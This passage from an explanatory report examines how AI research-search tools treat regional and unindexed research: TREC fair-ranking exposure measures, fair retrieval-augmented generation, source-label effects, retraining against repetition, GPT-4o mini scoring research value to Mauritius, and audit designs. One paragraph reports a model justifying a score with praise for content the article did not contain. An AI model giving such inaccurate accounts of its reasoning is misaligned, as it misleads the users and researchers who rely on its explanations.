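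Some people may not want a model to learn from their work. An open licence gives legal permission, but many authors chose theirs before language models existed. Others with an interest in the text may never have had a choice. If a botanist publishes an open access article on a community's medicinal plants, only the botanist agrees to the licence, not the people who explained the plants. Common Corpus also contains old New Zealand newspapers, some of them partly in Māori. Their copyright has expired, so using them is legal, but that doesn't show whether Māori communities approve.

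Langlais and colleagues record the source and licence of most documents, so a developer could remove a journal's articles before training if its editors or a community objected. The articles are harder to remove once a model has learned from them. If a model instead looks articles up in a search database, the database's owner can delete a record at any time, and the model will no longer find it there.

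## Changing how models rank, judge and are tested

A search tool's collection may include a Ghanaian hospital survey, but the tool may rank it too low for it to reach the model. Even if the survey does reach the model, the model may give more weight to a figure from a better-known journal. Developers can address both problems without expanding the collection by changing how the tool ranks papers or how the model weighs its sources. Most tests of these remedies measure how evenly a system treats different groups, and few check whether its answers improve.

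### Sharing out attention in scholarly search

The most relevant trials come from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations that the US standards agency NIST organises. From 2019 to 2022 it included a Fair Ranking track, in which teams tried to produce rankings that were useful to the searcher and fair to different groups. In the first two years, the teams worked on academic search, using real queries and abstracts from Semantic Scholar.

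NIST staff looked up the country where each author worked. The organisers then used the International Monetary Fund's classification to group authors by whether they worked in advanced or developing economies. In 2019 they also tried grouping authors by their citation records. They kept the groups secret until teams had submitted their rankings. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) reports that 81% of the papers with country data had authors only from advanced economies, and 13% had authors only from developing ones.

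To measure attention, the organisers imagined a reader who works down the list and may stop after any paper, either satisfied or bored. A paper's *exposure* is the chance that the reader gets as far as that paper:

*exposure at rank i = 0.5^(i−1) × the chance that none of the papers above satisfied the reader*

*Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) puts the probability that a relevant paper satisfied the reader in 2019 at 0.7. If every paper is relevant, exposure therefore falls to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 of its previous value at each step.

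Suppose a search returns five equally relevant papers with one author each. Four authors work in advanced economies, and the fifth works in Ghana. The table shows what happens when the Ghanaian paper moves from rank 5 to rank 2, using the 2019 formula, the gentler one from 2022, and a simple assumption about language models:

| | 2019 formula | 2022 formula | A model that reads all five papers equally |
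|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure at rank 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank 2 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank 3 | 0.0225 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Rank 4 | 0.0034 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Rank 5 | 0.0005 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Ghanaian share with the paper at rank 5 | 0.04% | 12% | 20% |
| Ghanaian share with the paper at rank 2 | 12.8% | 28% | 20% |

The 2019 track defined a group's fair share of attention as its share of relevance, which is 20% here. The Ghanaian author gets too little attention at rank 2 and would get 85% at rank 1, so no single ranking is fair. The organisers therefore scored many rankings of the same query together. A system that put each of the five papers first equally often, and shuffled the rest, would give every author 20%.

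Shuffling papers makes rankings less relevant. In 2019, a system that ranked papers at random did well on fairness but worst of all on relevance. Which systems looked fairest also changed when the groups were based on citation records instead of economies.

In 2020 the best entries all varied their rankings from one repetition of a query to the next. *University of Washington at TREC 2020 Fairness Ranking Track* (2020) inferred authors' characteristics and adjusted its rankings to balance them. In the task of searching the whole collection, its ordinary keyword search scored 0.748 on the track's measure of unfairness, where lower is better. Its adjusted rankings scored between 0.769 and 1.056, so trying to balance groups evidently doesn't guarantee a fairer result.

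The organisers based relevance on users' clicks, and they acknowledge that users may click on authors they have heard of. If so, these relevance judgements favour well-known authors. The groups also don't reflect whether a journal is indexed, so a Ghanaian author counts the same in *Nature* as in an unindexed local journal. The IMF also classes China as a developing economy.

The TREC Fair Ranking Track moved to Wikipedia in 2021, with articles grouped partly by geography. For 2022, Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track*, set each region's target halfway between its share of the relevant articles and its share of the world's population. A region with 4% of the relevant articles and 18% of the world's people would get a target of 11%. They chose this compromise because Wikipedia's coverage is biased and a ranking can only promote articles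 that exist. To keep a random list from winning, they also multiplied the fairness score by a relevance score.

A population target would be harder to justify in a search for medical evidence. If only four of 100 relevant papers came from a region, the tool would have to rank those four unusually high even when better studies existed. A target based on relevance avoids this, as long as fame doesn't influence the people or models judging relevance.

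### When the reader is a model

The last column of the table follows *Towards Fair RAG* (Kim and Diaz, 2024), which assumes that a model gives equal attention to every document it receives and none to the rest. If the model receives five documents, a paper that moves from rank 6 to rank 5 goes from no attention to a fifth of it, and moving up to rank 2 changes nothing further. Real models respond somewhat to the order of documents, but the cut-off probably matters more. In Consensus, for example, the important cut-off would be after the top 20.

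Kim and Diaz tested 12 combinations of search method and language model on seven tasks. They randomised the rankings to different degrees, so that different useful documents could appear in the five places the model could read. Almost complete randomisation made the output significantly worse in most cases. Milder randomisation seldom did, and sometimes improved it, perhaps because it displaced high-scoring documents that distracted the model.

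Fairer rankings usually led the models to draw on their sources more evenly, though they also drew on fewer of them. The experiment used small models that are now several years old, and it examined fairness between individual documents. If a tool gives Ghanaian papers low scores because few people have cited them, randomising around those scores will only partly correct the problem.

### Hiding the source

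Telling models to ignore sources has had little effect, so a tool could remove the names of journals, authors and universities before passing articles to the model. Journals have long done this with human reviewers. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions.

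In their own experiment, GPT-4o mini recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when a paper had a named author than when it had none, a difference of about a quarter of the average rejection rate. Hiding names therefore makes the model stricter as well as changing whom it favours. Names would have to be hidden on every paper, because a model that saw names on only some papers might favour those. This could already be putting small journals with incomplete records at a disadvantage.

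Hiding a paper's origin is also harder when the research is local. A tool can delete "University of Ghana" from the top of a hospital survey, but it can't delete Ghana from the text without making the findings useless. If the model's preference depends on the country, much of that preference could remain after the university's name is removed.

The bigger cost is that labels carry real information. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a ranking that uses them on 120 health documents. They gave each type of source a reliability weight and calculated:

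*score = similarity to the question × reliability of the source type*

Precision among the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72, or from about 2.4 good documents to 3.6. A tool that ignored sources would not have achieved that improvement. However, the test favoured labels because the source type was enough to identify the unreliable documents.

The same formula could do harm if its weights carried the index's choices into the search results. Suppose a developer gives journals in Scopus a weight of 1.0 and all others 0.6. An unindexed Ghanaian article with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.54, so it ranks below an indexed foreign article with a similarity of only 0.6.

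As a compromise, the model could first extract each study's date, sample size, methods and result without seeing where it was published. It would then see specific facts about the source, such as whether the journal has retracted the article. The tool would still show the journal's name to users, who may have good reasons to care about it. This approach would remove the most arbitrary use of prestige while keeping evidence of reliability, but it needs testing against a tool that shows the model everything.

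### Training a model to discount repetition

After finding that repetition could outweigh a source's label, Schuster and colleagues retrained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to resist it. Their method uses two copies of the model, a *teacher* that stays the same and a *student* with some extra parameters that training can adjust:

1. The teacher receives two conflicting tables, each shown once, and assigns a probability to each answer.
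2. The student receives the same tables, but one of them appears twice.
3. Training adjusts the student until its probabilities are close to the teacher's.
4. The student also practises on tables without repetition, so that it keeps the teacher's preferences between sources.

The training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

*loss = 0.2 × D(without repetition) + 0.8 × D(with repetition)*

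D measures how far the student's probabilities are from those the teacher gave when nothing was repeated. Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 0.64 to the birth date that a government registry lists for an engineer, and the student gives it only 0.30 when the rival table appears twice. Training pushes the student's probability towards 0.64.

Schuster and colleagues trained the student on 1,500 conflicts that named newspapers and individuals as sources. They then tested it on government agencies and social media users, which were not in the training data, and added an instruction to consider credibility. When a government agency competed with a table that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 percentage points to 9.55. The model's preference for the agency fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, retaining about 72.5% of its strength. Against social media users, the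 effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, while the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

This could help a Ghanaian survey whose figure appears less often in the search results than a British one. But the method is designed to preserve the model's preferences between sources, so a model that already favours British journals will go on favouring them.

The training might also make the model discount independent studies that agree. Four such studies are much better evidence than one, whereas four passages that repeat one study should count once. The model could not learn this difference from its training examples, which contained exact copies of short tables. Schuster and colleagues note that removing duplicates from the collection would have worked in their simple setting. With real articles, a tool would first have to identify which passages rely on the same patients.

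### Asking whether research is useful to Mauritius

A model's judgement also depends on the criteria in its instructions. Nunkoo and Thelwall (2026), in *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT*, asked GPT-4o mini to judge research by its value to one country. They took English-language articles that Scopus listed for 2015 to 2021 with at least one author based in Mauritius, then removed articles with no abstract and those with the shortest abstracts, which left 1,566.

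The researchers gave the model only titles and abstracts, and it scored each article from 1 to 4 under three sets of instructions. The first set used Britain's national criteria for research quality, which are originality, significance and rigour. The second kept those criteria but defined significance as significance to Mauritius. The third dropped originality and rigour and based the score only on the article's value to Mauritius. This third set listed the country's main sectors, including sugar cane, tourism and renewable energy. Nunkoo, who had chaired the national committee on research strategy, helped choose the sectors. The researchers averaged ten scores for each article under each set of instructions.

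| Average score | Health and life sciences | Physical sciences and engineering | Social sciences | Arts and humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quality | 2.97 | 2.68 | 2.64 | 2.82 |
| Quality, with significance to Mauritius | 3.00 | 2.75 | 2.72 | 2.88 |
| Value to Mauritius | 2.26 | 1.86 | 2.59 | 1.82 |
| Number of articles | 791 | 447 | 307 | 21 |

Adding Mauritius to the quality criteria made little difference, as quality scores with and without this change were strongly correlated. The scores for value to Mauritius had almost no correlation with standard quality scores, and in the social sciences the correlation was slightly negative. Their correlations with citation rates were also weak and mostly negative, whereas standard quality scores rose somewhat with citations. A tool that ranks Mauritian research by citations would therefore do little to help users find the work that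 this model scored as valuable to the country.

The articles that scored highly for value were broadly plausible choices. Articles on education, food, solar energy and government policy had high value scores relative to their quality scores, while those on theoretical chemistry and the classification of new species had low ones. In each of the three larger fields, the researchers ranked articles by how high their value score was relative to their quality score. Between 47 and 50 of the top 50 mentioned Mauritius in the title or abstract, compared with at most one of the bottom 50.

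That result may mean the model was mostly spotting the country's name, which an ordinary keyword search could do. Two of its scores suggest it did more. It gave a high score to an article about irrigation software for sugar cane whose abstract never mentions Mauritius, and a low score to an article that mentions the island only because some laboratory monkeys live there. Deleting the name from every abstract and rescoring the articles would show how much the scores depend on it.

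The model's explanations for its scores deserve less trust. Nunkoo and Thelwall quote one for an article about concrete made with sugar cane ash, but it contains praise for the article's contribution to "electrospun scaffolds for tissue engineering". Either the model made this up or the researchers matched the explanation to the wrong article.

The researchers had no expert ratings to check the scores against, because they could not find anyone with wide enough knowledge of the Mauritian economy who would rate even 50 articles. They suggest that a proper test would need about 500, so they claim only that the results are plausible.

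The study also can't show how the model would treat the local journals that Scopus omits, because every article came from Scopus and was in English. The method doesn't need an index, since it uses no citations and would work on any collection of titles and abstracts. A natural next step would be to test it on unindexed journals.

A search tool could let users sort results by local value, but this shouldn't replace checks on quality. The third set of instructions doesn't cover rigour, so a badly run trial of a sugar cane fertiliser could score higher than a sound one on a subject with no obvious local use. The score also ignores indirect benefits. Nunkoo and Thelwall point out that a study of an obscure fungus may help a country keep expertise it will need later.

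### An audit from database to answer

Researchers have already used most of the measures needed to find out where a tool loses regional research. Combining them would work better than adding another single test, because each measure covers only part of the process:

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage and representation ratio of the database | Journals the tool can't find | Whether the tool uses the journals it holds |
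| Recall of matched articles with search off | Findings the model doesn't remember | Why it doesn't remember them |
| Exposure among the documents the model receives | Papers that ranking leaves below the cut-off | Whether the model uses what it receives |
| Selection rate ratio | Papers the model receives but seldom cites | Whether those papers were weaker |
| Swapped labels on identical text | The effect of a source's name | Disadvantages from language or style |
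| Repeated passages | Answers that follow the most frequent figure | Whether real agreement comes from independent studies |
| Localisation share | Reliance on foreign sources | Whether good local sources exist |
| Answers that experts have checked | Errors that reach the user | Which step caused them |

The selection rate ratio comes from *Who Gets Cited?* (Jiangen He, 2026), a study of gender. It is a group's share of the papers a model selects, divided by that group's share of the candidate papers. If 4 of 20 candidate papers are Brazilian (20%) and 1 of the 10 papers the model cites is Brazilian (10%), the ratio is 0.5.

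That study gave four models the titles and abstracts of references from 660 articles, with invented male or female author names. Each reference appeared with both male and female names, so differences in quality could not explain the result. GPT-4o selected more of the papers with male names unless the list was evenly balanced, and some models tended to favour whichever gender was in the majority. If models treat regions in the same way, Brazilian papers would do worst in a list of mostly American ones. Auditors should therefore test lists with different proportions of papers from each region.

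They should run all the measures on the same questions so they can trace an error to its cause. Suppose a tool gives a nurse the wrong infection rate for Ghanaian hospitals. If the database lacks the local survey, its coverage needs to improve. If the database has the survey but the model never receives it, the ranking is at fault. If the model receives the survey but gives the British figure instead, swapping the journals' names and removing repeated passages would show whether the names or the repetition caused the error.

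Auditors should ask questions in local languages as well as English, because the language can change which sources a tool finds. They should also repeat each question, since the same tool may cite different papers a few days later. Where a company gives access to the model's probabilities, auditors should examine those too, because Macharla Vasu and colleagues found preferences there that rarely changed the final scores.

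An audit of indexing would also need matched pairs of indexed and unindexed articles. The auditors could keep some of the groupings secret, as in the early TREC tracks. Otherwise a company could adjust its tool only for the groups in the test.

### Diverse citations and accurate answers

The first seven measures in the table can all improve without any answer becoming more accurate. Suppose a company changes its ranking, and the share of African papers among its citations rises from 5% to 20%. If experts judge 80 of 100 answers about African health to be correct both before and after, the company has given African authors more credit but has not helped the nurse. If only 70 are correct after the change, the nurse is worse off.

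Models tend to produce more balanced text when their sources are more balanced. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) reports that when a ranking gave demographic groups more equal exposure, the generated text also represented them more equally. This result does not show whether the text was accurate.

The link between exposure and accuracy is much less regular. *Who Benefits from RAG?* (Dehghan and McDonald, 2026) tested two small models on writing Wikipedia articles from their titles, and titles from the articles, with and without searching for related pages. Searching improved the average result but usually widened the gaps between groups of subjects. With one model and search method, the gap between the best and worst of four popularity groups grew from 8.3 to 20.8 points for articles about geography.

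Showing the model more documents from a group was associated with better results for that group in some cases and worse results in others, possibly because the model had the most room to improve on subjects it knew least about, even when the search found few documents on them. The scores are only a rough guide to accuracy because they measured how closely the wording matched Wikipedia's. The groups also were not regions.

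More diverse citations can still be useful, because they credit authors and let a reader in Accra find local work that the answer summarises badly or leaves out. But to show that its tool has become more reliable for African users, a company has to check the tool's answers and publish the results separately for each country and language.
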